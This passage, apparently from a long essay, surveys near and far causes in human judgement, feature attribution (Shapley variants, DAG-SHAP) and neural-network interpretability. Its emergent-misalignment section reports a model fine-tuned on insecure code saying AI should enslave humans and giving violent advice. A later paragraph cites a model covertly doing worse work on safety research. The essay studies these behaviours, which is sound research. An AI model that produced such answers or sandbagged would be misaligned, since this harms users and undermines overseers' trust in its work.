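Müller's own study, published in January 2026, suggests the opposite. It tested 47 people who had never trimmed a horse's hooves. In one of its five problems, an overgrown hoof wall acts as a lever and tears the neighbouring tissue. Bacteria then infect the cracks and cause thrush. Disinfecting the cracks treats the thrush, but it returns within days unless someone also corrects the shape of the hoof.

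For each problem, participants rated six remedies and chose the best. One treated only the symptom, two corrected a cause fairly close to the problem, and one corrected a cause three steps further back, in another part of the hoof. The other two were useless or harmful. Müller varied how much participants knew about the remedies, from their names alone to a diagram of 18 to 20 boxes with the path from the chosen remedy to the problem highlighted. Each participant received every level of information once, each time with a different problem.

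| Information about the remedies | Treat the symptom | Correct a nearby cause | Correct the furthest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 25 | 15 | 2 |
| Whether each one helps | 18 | 28 | 1 |
| The main mechanism | 22 | 20 | 5 |
| Every step of the mechanism | 22 | 16 | 9 |
| Every step, in a full diagram | 22 | 14 | 11 |

When participants saw only the names, 53% chose to treat the symptom, and 47% still did so with the full diagram. Müller calls this persistence "concerning". As the mechanism became clearer, choices of the furthest cause rose from 4% to 23%, but this increase came from the nearby causes, not from the symptom.

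The symptom remedy was the most popular single option at every level of information, but the remaining votes were split among three remedies for underlying causes. Whenever participants had any causal information, more than half of them chose one of those three. With the full diagram, 25 participants did so and 22 chose the symptom remedy. The ratings were closer than the choices. On a scale from −5 to 5, participants who saw the full diagram rated the symptom remedy 3.6 on average and the most upstream remedy 3.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

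Treating a symptom is also different from acting on a near cause. In the chain A→B→E, disinfecting the hoof acts on E, while trimming the nearby wall acts on B. If people generally preferred near causes, the remedies that act on B should have been popular, but they became less popular as participants learned more. Müller notes that earlier studies also found people least willing to intervene in the middle of a chain.

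### Why the studies disagree

Müller considers whether the task's format could explain the conflict. In the earlier studies, people typically saw a causal chain and chose a point on it, so the root cause was easy to identify. Müller's participants chose from a list of quite different actions, and some were surprised to learn afterwards that they had treated symptoms. But the symptom remedy was no less popular when every remedy appeared on the same diagram, so the format can't fully explain the conflict.

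Diagrams seem to affect which cause people choose, though not always in the same way. In *Less is more*, a study of when causal diagrams help people make decisions, participants chose between a direct and an indirect cause. The vast majority chose the direct cause when they had no diagram or a complex one, but significantly fewer did so with a simple diagram. In Müller's study, by contrast, participants chose the furthest cause most often when they had the most complex diagram. The highlighting may have helped, since participants didn't have to find the relevant path themselves.

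Similarity between the treatment and the problem is another possible explanation. Disinfectant is an obvious treatment for an infection and goes where the infection is, while trimming a different part of the hoof looks unrelated. The experiments on mental disorders avoided this difficulty by swapping the positions of the biological and psychological symptoms, so each kind of treatment matched the root cause equally often.

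Participants may also have felt more certain that treating the symptom would work. They knew the horse had thrush, but the diagrams showed only how such problems generally arise, so they could not be sure that this horse's hoof wall was too long. Disinfecting involved one step, while the most upstream remedy worked through seven or eight, any of which might fail. People also tend to assume that effects fade as they spread, as White found with food webs.

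However, more people chose the most upstream remedy when they could see all its steps than when they knew only that it helped, so a long causal chain alone did not put them off. Seeing how trimming one part of the hoof could affect another apparently mattered more than the number of steps in between.

Participants may have chosen the disinfectant because an infected hoof needs cleaning whatever caused the infection. Müller acknowledges that some people may have considered disinfecting necessary without thinking it sufficient. They could choose only one remedy as the best, although a good farrier might both disinfect and trim the hoof. Müller also doubts that experts would show the same preference for treating symptoms.

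### How the task changes the answer

Together, the experiments suggest that people have no single preference for near or far causes. When choosing between complete explanations, people favour a root cause that accounts for several nearer ones, but in a simple chain they rely mainly on probability. When choosing where to intervene on a chain, they tend to choose the beginning, especially if they want a lasting solution. But when given a list of practical remedies, many choose to treat the symptom.

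These tasks all differ somewhat from answering a "why" question. Hilton and colleagues came closer when they asked people to select explanations from causal chains, and people's choices depended on whether the causes were physical events or human actions. Someone asked why their engine overheated could easily name the failed pump, yet still book regular services for their next car.

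## How feature attribution divides credit between near and far inputs

A feature attribution method divides a model's prediction into amounts credited to each input, usually without examining the model's internal workings. If one input causes another, dividing the credit means choosing how much to give the near cause and how much to give the far one, as people do when they explain events. A person can make this choice afresh each time, but the method's formula settles it in advance, and users may not realise that there was a choice.

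Suppose a model predicts whether a car's engine will overheat. It receives two inputs: whether the owner skipped the service (X1) and whether the coolant pump failed (X2). In the fleet it is applied to, a quarter of owners skip the service, and the pump fails in all of their cars and in no others, so X1 determines X2. The model uses only X2. It predicts a 0.9 chance of overheating if the pump failed and 0.1 if it didn't, which averages 0.3 across the fleet. For a car with a skipped service and a failed pump, the prediction is 0.6 above that average, and the attribution method divides this difference between the two inputs.

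### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods use a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out what a team earns. Imagine that the players join the team one at a time, and credit each with the increase in earnings when they join. The increase may depend on who is already there, so we average it over every possible order of joining. This average is the player's Shapley value. If v is what a given set of players would earn, the value for the first of two players is:

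φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list the four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total.
- Linearity: if we add two games together, each player's credits add up too.
- Nullity: a player who never changes the earnings gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who always make the same difference get the same credit.

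To explain a prediction about a car, we treat the inputs as players in a game and let v be the average prediction when we know only some of them. We have to decide what to assume about the inputs we don't know. For marginal Shapley values, we draw them from cars picked at random, regardless of what we know about this one. For conditional Shapley values, we draw them only from cars that match what we know.

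| What we know | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Service skipped | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Pump failed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the marginal version, adding the service never changes the prediction, so the service gets 0 and the pump gets 0.6. In the conditional version, whichever input is added first raises the prediction by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.3.

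Both versions have drawbacks. The marginal version runs the model on cars that don't exist in this fleet, with a skipped service and a working pump. The conditional version gives credit for mere correlation, which can be badly misleading. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) describes a model that predicted people's risk of death from a health survey. In a comparison of a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old, the conditional method credited the extra years with lowering the risk. The 40-year-old also had low magnesium, which in this data suggested someone older than 40. Whenever the method considered magnesium first, adding the person's true age lowered the predicted risk.

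### Putting the far cause first

The symmetry condition forces the conditional method to split the 0.6 evenly, because the two inputs carry identical information. Frye and colleagues dropped this condition and let the user choose which orders count, which gives an asymmetric Shapley value. Their distal setting uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so the service gets 0.6 and the pump 0. Their proximate setting reverses the order, so the pump gets 0.6 and the service 0, because the pump screens off the service.

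The distal setting applies much the same rule that Spellman proposed for human judgements, so it doesn't always give the far cause more credit. For a model predicting the chances of overheating in the earlier fleet, where the links were uncertain, the distal setting would give the service 0.29 and the pump 0.40. The proximate setting would give all 0.69 to the pump.

Frye and colleagues tried the distal setting on a model that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They put age, sex, race and native country before inputs such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small symmetric value, but in the distal setting it received more credit than any other input, because it helped to predict several of the inputs after it.

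They also used the setting, with earlier readings placed first, to explain how a model detected seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity. Credit fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 of 178 readings. Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, so no part of a one-second recording was systematically more informative than the rest. The early readings got the credit because they came first in the ordering. The credit therefore shows how much the later readings add to the earlier ones, but not where the seizure began.

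### Direct and indirect effects

The conditional method can also give credit to an effect. Suppose the model receives a warning light as an input instead of the service history, and the light comes on exactly when the pump fails. The model's output still depends only on the pump. The light would get a credit of 0.3, although switching it on would not break anything.

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues avoid this by defining v as the average prediction if someone *set* the known inputs to their values. The light then gets 0, because setting it leaves the pump unchanged. The skipped service still gets 0.3, because making an owner skip the service does break the pump. This method also produces an even split in a worked chain from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026).

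Heskes and colleagues further divide each input's credit into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when the model receives the input's value and the unknown inputs stay as they were. The indirect effect is the further change in the prediction when the input's value alters those other inputs. The service's 0.3 is entirely indirect, and the pump's is entirely direct. Marginal values include only direct effects, so the service's marginal value is zero.

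Heskes and colleagues' main example is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects rentals. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, which is cool for October but warm for December, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal method explained both predictions in almost the same way, by the temperature. The asymmetric method gave most of the credit to the season, while the symmetric causal method credited both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues thought the symmetric method's explanation was the most natural, but they had not tested this on users. They thought the asymmetric method might be preferable when events have a clear order in time.

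### Following credit along the chain

Wang and colleagues gave credit to the links between inputs instead of to the inputs themselves. In the car example, the links from service to pump and from pump to prediction each carry 0.6. This is the same credit passing along the chain, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

Wang and colleagues describe each method as drawing a boundary around what counts as "the model", which helps explain why the other methods disagree. If the boundary lies just before the software, the pump is the input and gets the credit. If the boundary also includes the link from service to pump, the service is the input. On this view, the marginal and distal answers are both correct, but for different systems.

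Wang and colleagues also found that the distal setting can hide useful information. In the health survey, it gave serum protein no credit because a broader blood-protein variable came before it. A doctor who saw only those figures might not realise that changing serum protein would change the prediction.

### When the later cause takes the credit

Putting far causes first can give more credit to near ones. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that predicts 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The average prediction is 0.5. Knowing only one input leaves that average unchanged, so when the model predicts 1, whichever input comes second gets all 0.5 of the credit. Symmetric values average the two orders and give each input 0.25. But if we place X1 before X2 in the asymmetric method, X1 gets 0 and X2 gets 0.5, even if X1 has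 no influence on X2.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, showed that the problem is more general. The input considered first gets the credit for information that two inputs share, while the one considered second gets the credit for information they provide only in combination. The distal setting, which considers root causes first, therefore favours them only if the shared information matters more than the combined information.

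Combinations of this kind turned up often in real data. In a dataset on American communities, the share of people aged 12 to 29 explained 7.6% of the variation in violent crime, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.2%. Together they explained 22.7%, more than the sum of the two figures, though we might expect less because the two shares are closely correlated. Whichever variable was added second would get much more credit than it would alone.

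Kelen and colleagues suggest fixing this by using a model that adds up a separate function of each input, which rules out most such combinations. This can make the model much less accurate. On air-pollution data from five Chinese cities, the restricted model left 83% of the variation unexplained, compared with 63% for an unrestricted one. On data from a mobile phone network, where they allowed combinations within groups of related inputs, the restricted model left 47% unexplained and the unrestricted one 44%. They conclude that asymmetric values generally work well but are not always reliable for finding root causes.

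According to *cc-Shapley* (2026), an intermediate variable affects asymmetric values differently when a model infers causes from effects, as in a diagnosis. Suppose a model infers a pump failure from a hot engine and the steam that follows. In the distal setting, the heat comes first, so the steam gets no credit if it adds no information, even though the input at the far end got all the credit in the forward chain.

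### DAG-SHAP

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) proposed DAG-SHAP, a method that also credits links. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a diagram of causes whose arrows never lead back to where they started. DAG-SHAP activates the links one at a time, with every link into an input coming before any link out of it. It averages each link's credit over all the orders this rule allows, then gives each input the total credit of its outgoing links.

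Sun and colleagues want an attribution method to have four properties:

- Causality: credit depends on what would happen if someone intervened, and not on correlation.
- Efficiency: the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Externality: an input can get credit for what it achieves in combination with the inputs it affects.
- Exogeneity: an input gets credit only for what it contributes itself, and not for what it inherits.

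They judge that only DAG-SHAP has all four properties. Asymmetric values lack externality because the far input always comes first and so never gets credit for a combination. Shapley Flow lacks efficiency because the credits of successive inputs add up to more than the total. They also fault Shapley Flow for treating intermediate inputs as mere transmitters, although Wang and colleagues had dealt with this by adding a separate source of random variation for each variable.

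In a toy example for DAG-SHAP, X1 is a random number between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus another such number, and the output is the larger of X1 and X2. The output to be explained is 2, where X1 is 1 and X2 is 2, and the baseline is 0. Setting X1 to 1 makes X2 equal 1.5 on average, and X2's own random part supplies the other 0.5, so DAG-SHAP credits 1.5 to X1 and 0.5 to X2. Symmetric causal values credit 0.75 to X1 and 1.25 to X2, because half of the orders credit X2 with the part of its value that came from X1.

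Asymmetric values would also be 1.5 and 0.5 here, so this example doesn't show that DAG-SHAP improves on them. The two methods also agree about the car, giving the service 0.6 and the pump 0. They differ when a far input affects the output directly as well as through a near one. In the example where exactly one input must be 1, DAG-SHAP would give X1 about 0.17 and X2 about 0.33 if we drew a link of zero strength between them. That split is less uneven than 0 and 0.5, but adding a link that has no effect still changes the values.

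Sun and colleagues tested the methods on one artificial dataset and two real ones, and measured how far each method's credits were from a benchmark. These are the average errors when the model was a neural network:

| Method | Artificial data | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Symmetric causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
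| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

These results show that DAG-SHAP accurately calculates the credits its designers wanted, but not that those credits are right. Nobody knows the true credits, so Sun and colleagues had to construct the benchmark. They split inputs that had several outgoing links into copies with one link each, calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies, and added up the values. This method therefore relies on the assumption that credit belongs to links.

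### What a cause adds of its own

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, separate what a cause adds from what it inherits. Suppose a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. They ask how much delay B added to what it got from A, rather than how much earlier C would have arrived if B had been on time.

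A variable's intrinsic causal contribution is the amount by which knowing its noise, the random part that doesn't come from its causes, reduces our uncertainty about the outcome. To calculate it, we write each variable as a function of its causes and its noise, then substitute these equations into one another until the outcome depends only on the noise terms. We then average each term's reduction in uncertainty over the orders in which the terms could become known, as in the Shapley value.

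By this measure, the skipped service accounts for all of the variance (0.12) in the model's predictions across the fleet. The failed pump contributes nothing because that input duplicates the service history. Unlike the distal setting, this method doesn't require the far cause to come first, so in the example where exactly one of two inputs must be 1, it would credit both equally.

Another limitation is that the method explains why predictions vary across the fleet, but not why one car got a prediction of 0.9. The answer also depends on where the graph starts. If we left the service out, the pump would become the root cause and get all the credit.

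The method also needs the equations, which a graph and data may not determine. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a random key. Without the key, the data would look the same if the encrypted version were random noise unrelated to the original, even though the original contributes to the encrypted version and not to the noise.

### Which answer to ask for

The 0.6 has no single correct division, because the methods measure different things. Someone checking which inputs the software uses should want 0 for the service and 0.6 for the pump, because editing the service record in the database without changing the pump reading would not change the prediction.

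An audit for discrimination may need both orders. Frye and colleagues invented a university that admitted 62% of men and 38% of women. The gap arose only because most women applied to the more competitive department. In a second version, men at the university also recommended other men, but these referrals were not in the data. To tell the two cases apart, they considered department before sex, a variant of the proximate setting. Sex got no credit in the first case and some in the second. Symmetric values were generally nonzero in both, so they could not distinguish the two.

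This test assumes that choice of department is an acceptable reason for the gap. If X1 were a person's ethnicity and X2 their neighbourhood, the proximate setting would give ethnicity an attribution of 0, even though ethnicity determined every prediction, while the distal setting would give it 0.6. The auditor can use these figures to measure how much influence passes through neighbourhood, but still has to decide whether the model should be allowed to use neighbourhood.

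Engineers looking for the source of a fault usually want the far cause. In the phone network that Kelen and colleagues studied, a base station's configuration affects load and interference, which affect the quality of the radio channel and then download speeds. Blaming slow downloads on a poor channel would be accurate, but an engineer still wouldn't know which setting to change. Janzing's measure is closer to what engineers need when they want to know which train or component introduced a problem.

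Medical researchers can have a similar reason to credit distal causes. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, studied predictions of relapse in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Genes may act partly through the stage of the disease. Researchers often add genetic data to a model that already includes the stage, and conclude from the small improvement that genes hardly matter, which repeats the mistake of adjusting for a mediator. Van de Wiel and colleagues recommend the distal setting, which credits genes with these indirect effects.

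The same choice arises for gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in each input. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Integrated Gradients* that such methods rank a gene above the regulator that controls it. Their alternative passes credit back along the causal graph and was better at finding the regulators in simulated cells, but it drops the rule that an input the model does not use gets no credit.

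### Who supplies the graph

Marginal and conditional values can be calculated without information about what causes what, but all the causal methods require it. Users of *shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates several kinds of Shapley value, must specify at least a partial causal order and, for causal values, which groups of inputs share a hidden common cause. DAG-SHAP and Shapley Flow need a complete causal graph. Wang and colleagues drew their graph for the health survey from what they called a limited understanding of the subject.

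Software can try to infer the causal graph from data, as the method in *Causal SHAP* (2025) does. Frye and colleagues warned that such techniques vary greatly in how well they work, and that people rarely know the full causal structure of a dataset with hundreds of inputs. They advised users to have an expert check any causal assumption first.

In the car example, skipped services and failed pumps occur in exactly the same cars, so the data fit a causal arrow in either direction. If someone drew the arrow from the pump to the service, the distal setting would move the whole 0.6 to the pump, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

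## Explaining a neural network by its workings or by its training

Feature attribution divides credit among a model's inputs, but an output also depends on what the model does with those inputs, and on the training that made it work that way. In 2025 researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write computer code with security holes. When they then asked it for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. Going backwards from that answer, its causal history includes:

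- the last computation, which gave every possible next word a score
- the earlier layers of computation that led up to it
- the prompt, and the words the model had already written
- the fine-tuning, or further training, on insecure code
- the original training on a huge body of text, and the text itself
- the training objective, such as predicting the next word, which people chose

Training and the prompt both contribute to a model's answer, but neither causes the other, so they don't form a single causal chain. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the model computes, and the prompt supplies the input. The two combine only in the model's layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies those layers, mostly trace an answer back to the prompt and take the weights as given.

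### Direct and total effects inside a network

Each layer of a language model reads a running total, a long list of numbers, and adds its own output to that total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next word. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used this structure in *The Hydra Effect* to measure a layer's importance in two ways. They studied a 32-layer model as it completed factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

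A layer's direct effect is how much the score for the model's preferred word changes when we alter that layer's output and hold every other layer's output at its original value. Because the layers' outputs are added together, this is roughly the layer's own contribution to the score. To measure the total effect, we replace the layer's output, for example with its output on a different prompt, and let the later layers' outputs change as a result. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, while the last layers had only direct effects. Ranking layers by direct effect therefore favours proximal causes.

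For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of something they use. For example, if a layer adds 3 points to the score for "baseball" and later layers make up 2 of them when it is missing, its direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1. When they knocked out one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), a later one often compensated for part of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. Some of the last layers also normally lower the score of the preferred word, and they lowered it less when it had already fallen. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

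Like Suzy's rock, a layer can produce a result that would have come about without it. However, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes part of the apparent repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the running total. Because of this rescaling, removing one layer's contribution can enlarge the others even if no layer has changed what it does.

The result also depends on how researchers intervene. Usually they run the model on a prompt, replace one component's output with its output on an altered prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. They can also run the altered prompt and restore one component's original output. Roughly, the first procedure tests whether the component was necessary and the second whether it was sufficient. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues used both in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) to rank attention heads, the units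 that make up an attention layer. When the altered prompt only changed one word from singular to plural, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. When GPT-2 medium had to work out which of two people received something, the correlation was as low as 0.15. The rankings differ because a component's effect depends on what the other components are doing, so it may not have a single importance that can be measured.

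### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to draw the computation behind one answer as a diagram, called an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin. The researchers trace such an answer in five steps:

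1. They train a replacement for the layers that process information at each word. It consists of millions of features, few of which are active at once, and many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas".
2. For the prompt in question, they add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and freeze the model's attention, which determines which earlier words it draws on. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
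3. They draw arrows for the direct effects between features. An arrow's strength is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second.
4. They prune the graph. To find how much a feature influences the answer, they multiply the strengths along each path, after rescaling them, and add up the paths. They then drop the least influential features and arrows.
5. They group similar features by hand and test the resulting account on the original model.

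In the Dallas graph, one path runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another skips Texas. To test whether Texas was a mediator, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, and Haiku then output "Sacramento".

The researchers chose this example because it worked. By their estimate, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On prompts that excluded the easiest cases, the largest replacement for a smaller 18-layer model, run without error terms, chose the same next word as the original only half the time. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of a graph's features and other nodes, and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

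The error terms have no incoming arrows and, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "pop out of nowhere". They are root causes only because the tracing stops there. When someone asked Haiku for malicious software in oddly capitalised, misspelt words, it refused. Almost everything in the graph for those words was error, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

Freezing attention leaves another gap. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how Haiku knew B was right. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention patterns.

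The type of replacement also affects how distant a cause appears. In a prompt about capital cities, a version with separate features for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Ameisen and colleagues' preferred version merged them into one step, which makes the graph easier to read but hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features may reinforce each other in the original model. Predictions from the graphs are also more accurate a few layers after a change than many layers after it, so their longer chains are less reliable.

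Several groups have since tried to improve on these graphs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the error terms of learned features by tracing the model's own neurons. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preferences almost perfectly when the others were held at their average values. *ADAG* (2026) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) both automate the grouping and description of features, though the second tested its method on only one model and 15 reference graphs.

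A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates why direct effects can mislead. Two features responded to the word "green" and directly promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other did not change the answer. The second feature mostly fed into later features for numerical colour codes, and it did affect answers to questions about those codes. Across ten groups of similar-looking features, another model was somewhat better at guessing which feature mattered when it was given what each one fed into than when it was given the words each one directly promoted.

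### Tracing an answer to its training

We could find out how much a training example contributed to an answer by training the model again without that example. Repeating this for billions of examples would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. This technique calculates how giving the example slightly more weight in training would have changed the model, and how that change would have affected the probability of the answer. Roger Grosse and colleagues applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

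A single training example may have almost no influence on a model's answer even if the answer depends heavily on examples of that kind. If thousands of documents teach the same thing, removing one changes little, just as protecting a malnourished child from one infection leaves her exposed to the rest. Naming the kind of document may then be more informative than naming the most influential one.

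Training can also matter to someone who only wants to understand the finished network. Naomi Saphra argued in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism* that interpreting a model without studying its training is like doing biology without evolution. A part that looks important may be left over from an earlier stage. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of object. Omkar Ranadive and colleagues found in 2023 that these neurons appear in the first few rounds of training and then become much less common. Suppressing them early damaged training, but suppressing them later made little difference. Someone who deleted them from the finished network might wrongly conclude that they had never mattered.

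Later evidence from language models also supports Saphra. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues studied attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations. They showed, by intervening during training, that models needed this specialisation to develop their grammatical abilities. Examining a finished model could have shown that it had both the specialisation and the abilities, but not that the specialisation had led to the abilities.

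The Hydra effect may be another product of training. Nobody knocks out layers when using a model normally, so the ability to compensate for a lost layer seems useless then. McGrath and colleagues, citing Tinbergen's four questions, suggest that it might help during training if updates sometimes break a layer, but they emphasise that this is conjecture. Their model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), so they could rule out an earlier explanation that dropout causes the compensation.

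### Emergent misalignment at two distances

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) examines the model that had learned to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the model wrote such code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice, to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. This spread from a narrow task to general behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

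A proximal explanation cites what is active inside the model when it answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identifies a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Of the features the researchers tested, it was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction almost restored their normal behaviour.

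A more distant explanation cites the fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that models did not become misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the misalignment. It also mattered that the assistant in the examples gave people dangerous code without a good reason.

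Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents of the kind used in early training for the origins of the features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a character the models had already learned. But to show that these stories were necessary, someone would have to train a model without them.

Which explanation is better depends on which contrast we want to explain. If we ask why this model praises enslavement when the original GPT-4o does not, the fine-tuning is a good answer. It cannot explain why the same model answers one question badly and the next one well, because both answers come after the same fine-tuning. A difference in which features are active might explain that.

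The explanations also have different uses. Someone who knows about the persona feature can watch for it or suppress it in a finished model without access to the training data. The fine-tuning experiments are useful earlier, because people can use them to predict which datasets are risky and change those datasets before training. Neither explanation is complete, and Nature Asia notes that it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

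Researchers can sometimes connect a model's workings to its training by looking only at what fine-tuning changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this for a model trained to reason at length, which sometimes writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The largest contributions to that word came from features representing what the reasoning training had added, but some came from earlier words of the same kind, apparently through a copying ability that the model already had. Researchers may also find the right stage of training without finding the cause. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that a model's tendency to do worse work on safety research grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

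### What makes such an explanation good

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) require an explanation of a network's workings to give a causal chain from start to finish "without any unexplained gaps". The explanation must also concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it and make predictions that could turn out false. It must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers, a property they call explanatory faithfulness. Attribution graphs don't fully meet these requirements because they contain error terms and treat attention as frozen.

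But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee of safety would require much more precision. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they add criteria for choosing between rival explanations, since researchers have produced incompatible accounts of the same model. Good explanations should be simple, predict new observations and be hard to adjust when evidence contradicts them. They should also unify observations, a criterion Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current methods neglect. The toxic persona meets this last criterion well because one feature helps to explain bad answers on many subjects, much as Hummel's disease accounted for two others.

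Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish causal explanations from those that cite a purpose. This distinction helps clarify a confusing use of "distal" by Prashan Madumal and colleagues in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their system explains an agent's action partly by a later action that the first makes possible, as when a player in a strategy game builds barracks in order to train soldiers. They call the later action "distal", but it is not a distal cause of the earlier one, because it happens afterwards.

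A more basic objection is that a wrong explanation can pass causal tests. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a hypothetical model with two inputs that always have the same value, only one of which affects the output. A simplified account that attributes the output to the other input can still pass a standard formal test of whether it matches the model's causal structure, but it fails as soon as the inputs differ. One commenter replied that the account should state that it holds only when the inputs are equal. The author answered that this would make the account's predictions correct but would not make it a good explanation of the mechanism.

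The author seems right, but the puzzle is less serious when researchers can run the model on any input. They could set the two inputs to different values and see which one matters, just as one could change a car's service record without changing its pump reading. In a large network, it is hard to know which of the many things that normally occur together to separate.

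## What a short explanation conveys and when it misleads

A listener usually learns more from a short explanation than the speaker states. Suppose Suzy had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she knew one subject well and the other badly, but not which. If she tells you that she got in because she passed anatomy, you will probably conclude that anatomy was the subject she was likely to fail. People tend to cite the less usual of two necessary causes, so a listener who shares this habit can infer that the cited cause was the less usual one.

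### What hearers infer from the chosen cause

In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg use Suzy's exams to introduce two experiments on how people interpret explanations. They animated Gerstenberg and Icard's game of balls and blockers, in which one ball was less likely to get through. They also animated the story of the motion detector, in which one of two people was not allowed in the office. The outcome needed both causes in some cases, while either one was enough in others.

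The 154 participants in the first experiment knew how the two causes combined, but not which one was unusual. They learned that Ben, who had seen the whole scene, explained it by citing one of the causes. They then rated whether the cause he cited was the usual one or the unusual one, from 0 (certainly the usual one) to 100 (certainly the unusual one). The average rating was 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough.

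In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which cause was unusual and had to infer how the causes combined. On a scale where 100 meant that the outcome certainly needed both causes, they averaged 74 when Ben had cited the unusual cause and 27 when he had cited the usual one.

We can compare these answers with the explanations participants chose themselves. When choosing, 87% cited the unusual cause if both causes were needed, and 33% did so if either was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, hearing the unusual cause should raise the chance that both were needed to 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.33) = 73%, almost exactly what participants concluded. Hearing the usual cause should lower it to 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.67) = 16%. Kirfel and colleagues give 27.5% here, which is closer to the participants' answers but doesn't follow from the formula. People therefore seem to have inferred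 less from the usual cause than they could have.

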